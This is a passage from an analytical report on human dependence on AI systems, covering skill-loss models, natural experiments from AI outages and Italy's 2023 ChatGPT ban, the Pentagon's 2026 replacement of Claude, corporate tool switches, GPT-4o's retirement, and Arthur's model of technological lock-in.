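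In Lambiotte's main example, a population that has lost its skill returns to independent work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 32% of an expert's. If people relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to 49%. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold, but faster forgetting means that fewer AI users are enough to tip a population into dependence. Park and colleagues measured skill loss, so their data can't show whether a population could return, which depends on relearning.

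*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models AI-assisted work as losing value when more people produce similar things, which pushes some of them back to working alone. There are two stable outcomes, and therefore a possible trap, only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. In the paper's main example, that would require people who never practise to lose more than about 27% of their skill. The apparent loss among the Polish colonoscopy doctors was 21%, but nobody knows where it would have stopped.

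Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) derive a threshold from a different mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, people who study a problem for themselves also add to shared knowledge, but they ignore that benefit when deciding how hard to study. If AI advice is accurate enough, they may study so little that shared knowledge runs out. The agreement between these models is weak evidence that a threshold exists, because each assumes a feedback strong enough to produce one. Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis.

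### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful measurement would be a recovery curve. Researchers could remove AI from people who have relied on it for a long time and test them every week. Park and colleagues' equation predicts that people who have lost nearly all their skill will improve slowly at first and then faster, while Lambiotte's predicts that they will improve fastest at the start. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has a model in which people below a certain skill level keep declining after AI is removed unless someone retrains them. A quick recovery without retraining would be strong evidence against permanent loss. The researchers should then give the AI back to see whether people who have recovered their skill use it less than before.

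A threshold should also show up when AI becomes more attractive and then less so, for instance because its price falls and then rises. In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 of the value of expert work, and drops back only when the benefit falls to 0.325. If use and unaided skill returned to their old levels at the old price, there would be no sign of a trap. For this test, the price would have to change slowly, because people take time to react. Lambiotte found that faster changes made the gap between the two jumps look much wider than it was.

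Companies can't get these measurements from ordinary work, since people choose which tasks to do alone and may pick the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi recommend having people do randomly chosen tasks without AI. They also suggest testing the boundary between the two outcomes by delaying some people's access to AI. For people close to the boundary, a short delay should make a lasting difference to their skill. If early reliance on AI made no difference to the later skill of people who started out equally skilled, that would be evidence against the trap.

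## What happens when AI is taken away for a while

Testing the models of permanent skill loss would require people to go without AI for months. Most real interruptions are much shorter. Servers fail for an afternoon, a regulator blocks a service for a month, or researchers pay people to stop using AI for a few days. Outages and bans can be *natural experiments*, events outside the researchers' control that let them compare affected with unaffected cases.

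### What a short interruption can show

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star argued that people often see how far a technology reaches only when it breaks down. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies her point to language models. Its participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, so a survey about their habits would probably have missed much of their reliance on it.

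One problem with studies of adoption is that people choose when to start using AI. Interruptions such as OpenAI server failures avoid this problem because users don't choose when they happen.

It is harder to tell postponed work from lost work. Suppose an outage on Tuesday stops Dana, the invented analyst, from finishing a report, and she finishes it on Wednesday instead. Tuesday's figures show a loss and the week's figures show none. (If the client needed the report for a meeting on Tuesday, the delay was a real loss, whatever the weekly figures say.)

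A short outage also gives little evidence of how people would adjust to a long one. Over several months, they might do better than on the first day by relearning old methods, hiring staff or finding another supplier. Or they might do worse, once they had finished the tasks that could be done without AI and could no longer postpone the rest.

Most outages affect one company's system, so they mainly test supplier dependence and will usually understate technology dependence.

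### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, so researchers can see what changes within minutes of an outage. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, with an average of about two hours. Their university has published two figures for the fall, roughly 10% of average volume in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

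Trading dropped markedly only about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. If investors had been placing orders through ChatGPT, trading should have dropped at once, so they were more likely using it to digest information. Trading also fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for companies with more institutional shareholders that trade frequently.

Lin compared the result with earlier research on power cuts, which found that trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's importance. The US stock market is open for six and a half hours a day, so a 10% fall lasting two hours removes only about 3% of a day's trading.

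Small investors seem to have reacted to outages too. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Private individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow AI-generated readings of the news soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following them during outages.

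These falls do not show whether investors gave up the trades or made them later. If an outage ended at two o'clock and someone bought a share at three instead of one, He's comparison would count that as a lost trade. A test would have to include the hours after service returned. If investors made up a two-hour, 10% fall over the next four hours, volume would be only 5% above normal, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. For investors reacting to news, a delay may be as bad as a cancellation, because the price will have moved by the time they trade.

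It is also unclear whether the missing trades were worth making. Both studies found that prices fluctuated less during outages and that each trade moved prices less. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-informed investors had stopped trading. He's interpretation is nearly the opposite, that ChatGPT normally pushes many small investors towards the same opinion, so they overreact together, and an outage interrupts this. The two studies cover different investors and partly different periods, so both interpretations could be right. But if He's interpretation is right, some of the investors who lost access to ChatGPT were better off without it.

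Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions generally have several AI systems, and that fears of one outage shutting down the market are unwarranted.

### New programs stop, old ones keep running

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied automated trading on Ethereum during AI outages and in the days after them. Ethereum is a public blockchain that records the release of each new trading program and every trade the program makes. Wu matched these records with outages at Anthropic and OpenAI from January 2025 to October 2026. The table shows the estimated number of accounts releasing a new trading program after an eight-hour disruption, relative to a normal rate of 1.

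| Day | Accounts releasing a program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Over the first three days, the shortfall totals 0.85 of a normal day's releases (0.33 + 0.18 + 0.34). On the fourth day, releases are 0.23 of a day above normal, which reduces the shortfall to 0.62, or about 15% of four normal days' releases. Programmers therefore seem to have caught up on roughly a quarter of the delayed work by then, and they may have released more of it later in the week. The rebound is uncertain because its interval includes 1, and the interval for the four-day loss runs from 0.1% to 30.6%.

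An eight-hour disruption is also longer than usual. The relevant disruptions at the two companies averaged about 3.6 hours, which by Wu's formula would reduce that day's releases by about 16%, compared with 33% for eight hours.

The same accounts released other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, which makes it less likely that something else was keeping programmers from working. Programs already in operation also kept trading. Arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between markets, ran at 0.99 of the usual rate across outages at all the AI companies Wu tracked. Forced sales of collateral behind risky loans did drop, but the timing did not consistently match the start and end of outages, and Wu does not explain the drop.

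These traders apparently need AI to build programs but not to run them. A few hours without it cost them little, because their existing programs still work. They could lose much more after several months, once markets have changed and rivals have better programs.

In other jobs, people keep some of what they gained from AI. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months stayed faster when it went down. Their C was above their B, in the notation used for Dana, presumably because they had learned from the assistant's suggestions.

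### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Because hardly anyone had expected the ban, and it was prompted by privacy concerns rather than the state of the Italian economy, researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours.

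Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share prices of companies that were more and less exposed to ChatGPT, based on how many of their workers' tasks it could do or assist with. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones, after adjusting for how similar companies did elsewhere in Europe. The effect was largest for smaller and newer companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

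A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so the 9% fall is not a direct measure of how badly these companies needed ChatGPT. Suppose a company's profits are steady and investors want a return of 8% a year. Four weeks' profit is then worth about 0.6% of the share price, so losing all profit during the four-week ban would have justified a fall of only 0.6%. A fall of 9% equals more than a year's profit, so investors must have been worried about what would happen after April, unless something else was pushing the prices down. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban raised fears of stricter regulation, and they found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

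The share price therefore reflects the benefit investors expect from ChatGPT. A company that had never used ChatGPT but planned to would lose value under a ban, although its staff could work as before. Shares in Expert.AI, an Italian company that had just launched a product incorporating GPT, fell by about 8% on the day of the announcement, but investors may only have been worried about its sales. A company could also be helpless without ChatGPT for a month and lose little value if investors were sure the service would return.

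Bertomeu and colleagues found a more direct sign of lost work. Financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than analysts abroad who covered the same companies, though the analysts in Italy may have only postponed some of their forecasts.

Programmers' output is a still more direct measure, but the evidence is contradictory. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' software releases on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. This figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation. They normally released something on about 2.4% of days, so the fall was to about 1.2%. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

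*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper a year later and covers more than 36,000 users in four countries. It finds no significant change in overall output in the first four working days, although Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down by giving them faulty code that took a long time to fix, or by distracting them.

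*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole four weeks, using data on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. It found instead that productivity fell by 6.4% and that beginners lost the most. The longer period might explain the overall fall, because developers can keep a project going for a few days on work they have already done. The difference in length doesn't easily explain why beginners gained in one study and lost in the other. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so the effect on beginners remains unsettled.

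Bonabi and colleagues also report an 8.4% fall in skill acquisition, which they measured by developers' use of programming languages that were new to them. The ban may have prevented real learning, or it may only have stopped developers from publishing code that ChatGPT wrote for them in those languages, and this measure can't be used to distinguish between the two.

The ban also did not remove AI completely. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, still worked. Google searches for virtual private networks and use of Tor both jumped in the days after the ban. A virtual private network can make a computer appear to be in another country, and Tor hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky first suggested that developers lost time setting up these workarounds. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether workarounds or other AI systems affected their results and concluded that neither had much effect.

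The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it. Its effects are useful evidence of what early users gained from ChatGPT, but a poor guide to what a similar ban would do now.

### Four days without language models

Oh and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, asked frequent users to avoid all language models, not just one company's, for four working days. Participants had to score high enough on a questionnaire about dependence. Ten people completed the study: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and an English tutor. They wrote a diary entry when they felt the urge to use AI, at least five times a day, and gave an interview afterwards.

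Some participants put tasks off or dropped them. One graduate student said that, with the study over, she could start on things she had been putting off. An undergraduate gave up organising information, and said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week. Others did the work but lowered their standards, for example by sending a professor an email in imperfect English. The tutor took so much longer to find teaching materials that she rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

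Participants could have asked other people for help, but they were reluctant to bother anyone. One mentioned the Korean slang "finger prince", for someone who asks questions he could easily look up. When they did ask, some found people more helpful than AI.

They also regained things they had valued. They understood their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and they felt the results were their own. With time for fewer tasks, several worked out which skills mattered in their profession and found they had been handing some of those to AI. Not all wanted every skill back. The graduate student decided she was a researcher, not a developer, and did not need to learn to code without AI.

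Yet participants felt they had little choice about using AI, because everyone around them used it and going without felt like falling behind. One student's professor had told him to use a language model to get paperwork over with. Participants would face this pressure even if they had kept all their skills.

All ten said AI had held back their skills. The junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". He may be right, but nobody had tested him before he used AI, and he may never have learned to find bugs. Oh and colleagues see such gaps as signs that people have adapted their work to AI, and argue against treating them as individual failings or declining skill. We cannot tell adaptation from erosion using their study, because they measured neither earlier nor later performance. They also selected people who already seemed dependent, so we cannot infer how common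 these experiences are. The participants all knew they would have AI back after four days, so it made sense to put things off.

### Developers who kept tasks out of an experiment

People's reluctance to give up AI can make experiments that measure its value unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It began a second study that August with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers did not want to work without AI.

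The study had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to join. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason, although it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

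| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Same developers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates are probably too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and the other three take two hours each, a total saving of 31%. If she withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most and submits only the other seven to the study, the measured saving is only 10%.

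The study could also err in the other direction. It compares people working with AI (A) with the same people working without it after they have grown used to it (C). If their unaided skills have faded, the gap widens, and the measured benefit of AI includes that loss of skill. METR could detect this by comparing how long the ten returning developers took on similar tasks without AI before and now, provided they still submitted such tasks.

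Some press reports misreported METR's account as a finding that most developers refuse to work without AI. The 30% to 50% kept back only some tasks, and people who agreed to take part knew they would have to do others without AI. METR gives no figure for how many declined to join, and says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

Refusing a task also doesn't show that someone can't do it. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. At METR's rate, the developer would have earned $900 for the extra 18 hours. The developer evidently could do the work but found the prospect painful. That is a good reason to want AI, but it is weak evidence of lost skill.

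### When a companion goes offline

People who use AI for company may find an outage very hard even if they lose little output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The survey measured use, including use of general-purpose chatbots, so even the daily users may not be dependent.

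The institute also studied a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, a service for chatting with AI characters. During an outage one June, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many posts across several outages were negative, and many users described what they considered withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some users said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities, and some asked others for support.

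The posts are good evidence that some users suffer during outages, but they can't show what share of users do, or whether a doctor would agree that the symptoms are withdrawal. The forum has about 2.5 million users, so a thousand posts in an hour came from at most one user in 2,500. Users who weren't bothered had no reason to post, and some of those who did post may only have wanted to know whether the service was down. A comparison with the forum of an online game whose servers had failed would help show how much of the surge was ordinary annoyance.

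*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. It also notes that outages did not distress every user.

Another user in the same study wanted a familiar character back with its particular wording, emojis and punctuation. The same companion returns after an outage, but it may not return after other disruptions that *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists, including changes to the underlying model that alter how a character behaves while the service keeps running.

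### Lost benefit, skill erosion or distress

In most of these interruptions, people lost a benefit they had been getting from AI. None of the outage, ban or diary studies establishes that people's skills had eroded, because that would require a baseline from before they used AI.

| Result | Best classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Less share trading (Cheng and colleagues; He) | Lost benefit | Investors may have traded later, or been better off not trading |
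| Fewer new trading programs (Wu) | Lost benefit, partly postponed | More releases may have followed after the third day |
| Lower share prices in Italy (Bertomeu and colleagues) | Loss of expected benefit | Investors may have feared regulation more than the ban |
| Lower output over Italy's four-week ban (Bonabi and colleagues) | Lost benefit | Studies disagree about beginners |
| Slower, postponed or poorer work in Korea (Oh and colleagues) | Lost benefit, with some distress | Participants reported weaker skills, but nobody tested them |
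| Developers holding back tasks (METR) | Lost benefit that they avoided | Faded skills could also make unaided work unattractive |
| Anxiety among companion users (UK AI Security Institute) | Distress | Forum posts cannot show how common it is |

Distress is the hardest of the three to interpret. A housebound widower who is miserable when his AI companion goes offline may have a compulsion to use it, or he may miss it as he would miss a friend. His misery during the outage would look much the same in either case. Researchers would learn more from how he lives when the service is working and whether he has tried and failed to use it less.

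## Replacing one AI system with another

A customer who drops an AI supplier for good has to move the work somewhere else, whereas people who lose a system in an outage can usually wait for it to come back. The *switching cost* is the money and time spent on the move, plus the lost output. The US Defense Department faced that cost in 2026, when it replaced Anthropic's Claude with models from other companies.

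### Seven months to remove Claude

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Judson, Wingrove and Eastland, *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*). The deadline then moved twice. A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*), and a nearly identical memo of 2 April started the 180 days again (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

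| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth sets a six-month limit, ending 27 August | 0 |
| 6 March | First memo moves the deadline to 2 September | 7 |
| 2 April | Second memo moves it to 29 September | 34 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of classified work has moved | 195 |
| 5 October | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

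The department's announcement, which it also gave to MeriTalk, came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline but only six days after the last one.

Much of the delay had little to do with technology. The Air Force took a month and a half to issue an order less than a page long. In March, Air Force Times carried a Reuters report that some users were stalling, partly because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives and partly because they expected the dispute to be settled. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The removal took seven months in a reluctant bureaucracy, so a more willing one might have been faster.

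The case is much less informative about the rest of the switching cost. The department could have paid Anthropic up to $200 million under its contract, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of replacing Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that the change would be expensive and would reduce productivity, but he gave no figures for either.

### What had to be replaced

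Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, published in March, reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected most of the trouble to come from everything around the model.

First, the department used Claude inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and helps select targets. Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's Claude Code, and one Reuters source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so a prompt that works well with one must be retested with another. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

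Kahn described Claude's role on the classified networks as closer to a chatbot's than an agent's. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and could not set off a weapon. A system that carried out whole operations by itself would presumably have been harder to remove.

Any replacement also needed security approval. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Saunders estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving work off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

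The department finished well within Saunders's estimate, probably helped by pressure from leadership and the number of willing suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and by May the department had agreements with eight companies. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But Google was already a supplier, so this is weak evidence of how long a new supplier would have to wait.

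Kahn was also concerned about staff habits. People who use a model for months learn which of its answers need a second look. Suppose an analyst always checks dates because her model often confuses them. The new model gets dates right but mixes up place names, which she has never had to check. Kahn feared that *automation bias*, the tendency to leave too much to a machine, would be slightly worse during the changeover for this reason. She thought the heaviest users, who had built the most customised workflows, would be the most exposed. To test this prediction, which she made at the start, the department would have to compare how many errors got past its analysts before and after the switch.

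On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report all uses of Claude by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Contractors had to find each use before they could replace it, and Breaking Defense points out that an accurate inventory can be hard to produce. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to an Anthropic model. A contractor that missed a use could have reported in good faith that it no longer used Claude.

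### Whether Claude was really gone

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave Vincent and other reporters the 90% estimate on 10 September. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic. His account of the switch differs from what other people told journalists. The BBC's report of 5 October, which MyJoyOnline carries in full as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, relies on former defence officials and contractors, several of them anonymous.

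| Question | Michael or the department | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Had Maven stopped using Claude? | Yes, "months ago" (10 September) | Claude was embedded in Maven, and the department was still using Claude in late September (BBC) |
| Did users like the replacements? | Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster (September) | Claude was the best, and Grok often answered the same question inconsistently (a contractor, March) |
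| Had all use ended? | Yes (5 October) | Claude was still widely used before that statement (BBC) |

The first disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that it was in use the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, but the report does not date the Maven use to that week. Parts of the military also changed at different times. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven. The late use the BBC reported could have been part of the 10% of classified work that Michael said was still to move. But Michael was wrong if Claude was still running inside Maven in late September.

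The two opinions of the replacements could both be right, since they were given six months apart. The contractor was comparing the models available in March, and Michael was talking about newer ones. Each also had a reason for his view. Michael had helped make the decision he was defending, and people who had worked hard to get staff using Claude had seen that work thrown away. A blind comparison, in which analysts did the same task without knowing which model they were using, would be better evidence than either opinion.

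The answer to the third question is also somewhat uncertain. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that the Pentagon was not using it for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This claim is narrower than the one the department made in October.

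One possible exception is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it in June, and that a new presidential memorandum allowed waivers for such cases. The March memo also allowed for exemptions, but said the department would consider them only for critical work with "no viable alternative". A list of the exemptions the department granted would be the best available record of what other suppliers could not replace.

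### AI in place of AI

In about seven months, during a war, the department moved nearly all of its classified work away from a supplier it had relied on heavily, even if a few uses remained. Its dependence on that supplier was therefore reversible, but the switch did not test its dependence on AI itself, because other companies' AI took over the work.

Reuters' March report is the only account of the department working without AI. An official said that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, work that Claude had done before. Some tasks therefore had a fallback, but the official did not say how much longer it took, or whether anyone could have worked that way at the pace of the Iran war. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days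 of analysis.

The department could also keep using Claude until the replacements were ready, which greatly reduces the amount of lost work. Dana, the invented analyst, writes 16 reports a month with AI and 7 without it. If her supplier shut down and a replacement took seven months to arrive, she would write 63 fewer reports. If she could keep the old system for those seven months, and then wrote 14 reports a month for three months while she got used to the new one, she would write only 6 fewer. The Pentagon's seven months are a fair guide to how long a planned departure takes, but a customer whose supplier suddenly shut down would be without the system for that time.

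Officials seem to have recognised the danger. Michael told reporters in September that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because any supplier might fall behind its rivals and leave the military with an inferior system. In May he had promised that the Pentagon would never again rely on a single provider, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). An Oracle executive told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that the department wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers.

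The June memorandum made this general policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum requires agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, and to make sure nobody can disable or alter, without prior approval, an AI system the military depends on. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the policy would matter only if officials wrote it into each contract. Having several suppliers will make the next switch easier, but staff who can always turn to another model have less reason to practise working without AI, and may become less able to do it.

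### Companies that changed coding tools

Microsoft's switch from Claude Code to its own GitHub Copilot took much less time. In December 2025, the company opened Claude Code to thousands of employees, alongside Copilot CLI, a programming agent that developers run by typing commands. Claude Code became the more popular of the two. About six months later, Microsoft told the division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams to stop using Claude Code by 30 June, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*.

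The press mostly attributed the decision to cost, and 30 June was the end of Microsoft's financial year. Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of the division, said instead that Copilot CLI was a product Microsoft could shape to its own needs. Cost is a plausible motive. AI companies charge by the amount of text their models process, so heavy use by staff can be expensive. Mint's *AI was supposed to cut costs* reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

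Switching was easier for Microsoft's programmers than for the Pentagon's analysts. The programmers had used Claude Code for only half a year, already had its replacement, and did not have to wait for clearance to use a classified network. They did not necessarily have to change models either, since TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* notes that Claude models would remain available inside Copilot CLI. A programmer who stopped using Anthropic's tool in June could have kept using its model in July. Microsoft would then have gained more control over its staff's software while still depending on Anthropic for the underlying model.

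Spending is a better sign of how far a company has moved. Kanchwala, in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, cites figures from The Information, a technology news site. Microsoft had cut its planned annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third, from $1 billion to about $670 million. At Meta, the number of people using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Both companies substantially reduced their reliance on Anthropic without ending it.

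They are also unusual customers because both make AI tools of their own, whereas a hospital or law firm leaving a supplier would have to find another and negotiate a price. Nobody has published figures on how much the programmers produced before and after the change. Many of them preferred Claude Code, but that does not show that they became less productive without it.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

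Some people want one particular model, so a replacement is no use to them. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within a week it had returned to their menus. He also said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it retired the model.

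On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks. It did so on 13 February despite further protests, though business customers could keep using the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people with free accounts could not choose it after August. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI, some subscribers had asked for more time to move their creative work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

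More time helps only with the first of these. Subscribers had both models for six months, long enough to learn how to get good work out of the new one, so those who still chose GPT-4o in January probably liked it better. Their attachment fits neither kind of dependence well. Switching to another company's system would relieve supplier dependence but not this attachment, and they still had other AI systems to use. Their attachment also doesn't show that they *depended* on GPT-4o, since people can miss something badly and still manage without it.

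GPT-4o subscribers also had no say in the timing, whereas the Pentagon kept Claude running until it had a replacement and Microsoft chose its own deadline. Subscribers could not keep a copy of GPT-4o because OpenAI ran it on its own servers and had never released it for others to run.

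## How technologies become locked in

The Defense Department could replace Claude in seven months because other companies had models ready. Many older technologies have been much harder to replace. Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that more than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge (the distance between the rails) that began with horse-drawn coal carts, although engineers have usually favoured wider ones. This is an example of *lock-in*, in which switching costs keep a technology in use even when a better alternative exists.

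### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained lock-in by *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each new adopter as more people adopt it, for example because engineers fix its faults and schools teach people to use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between two technologies, A and B. Some people naturally prefer A and others B. They arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

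Take someone who prefers B. Before anyone has adopted either technology, B is worth b to her and A is worth a. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds s to its value. If m people have already chosen A and n have chosen B, she chooses A when

a + s·m > b + s·n

which is the same as

m − n > (b − a)/s

With b = 10, a = 4 and s = 0.5, the threshold is (10 − 4)/0.5 = 12. She chooses B as long as A leads by 12 or fewer. Once A leads by 13, she and everyone like her choose A, as do the people who preferred A all along, so A's lead can only grow.

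Suppose the people who prefer A are equally common and have the mirror-image values, 10 for A and 4 for B. Each arrival then raises or lowers A's lead by one, with equal probability, until one technology is 13 ahead. If A leads by x, its chance of winning is (13 + x)/26.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Extra value B would need to win back its natural supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
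| 1 | 54% | none |
| 6 | 73% | none |
| 12 | 96% | none |
| 13 | 100% | just over 0.5 |
| 100 | 100% | just over 44 |

On average, 169 people choose between technologies A and B before one wins. If a few more supporters of A than of B happen to choose early, A will probably win, even though half the population prefers B. A historian who looked only at the result might conclude that A was better.

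In this example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also gave one in which everyone has the same values and the market still goes wrong:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The first person chooses A because they get 10 from it and would get only 4 from B. That choice makes A more attractive to the next person, and so on, so no one adopts B. The fifty-first person gets 15 from A, but would have got 19 from B if the first fifty people had chosen B.

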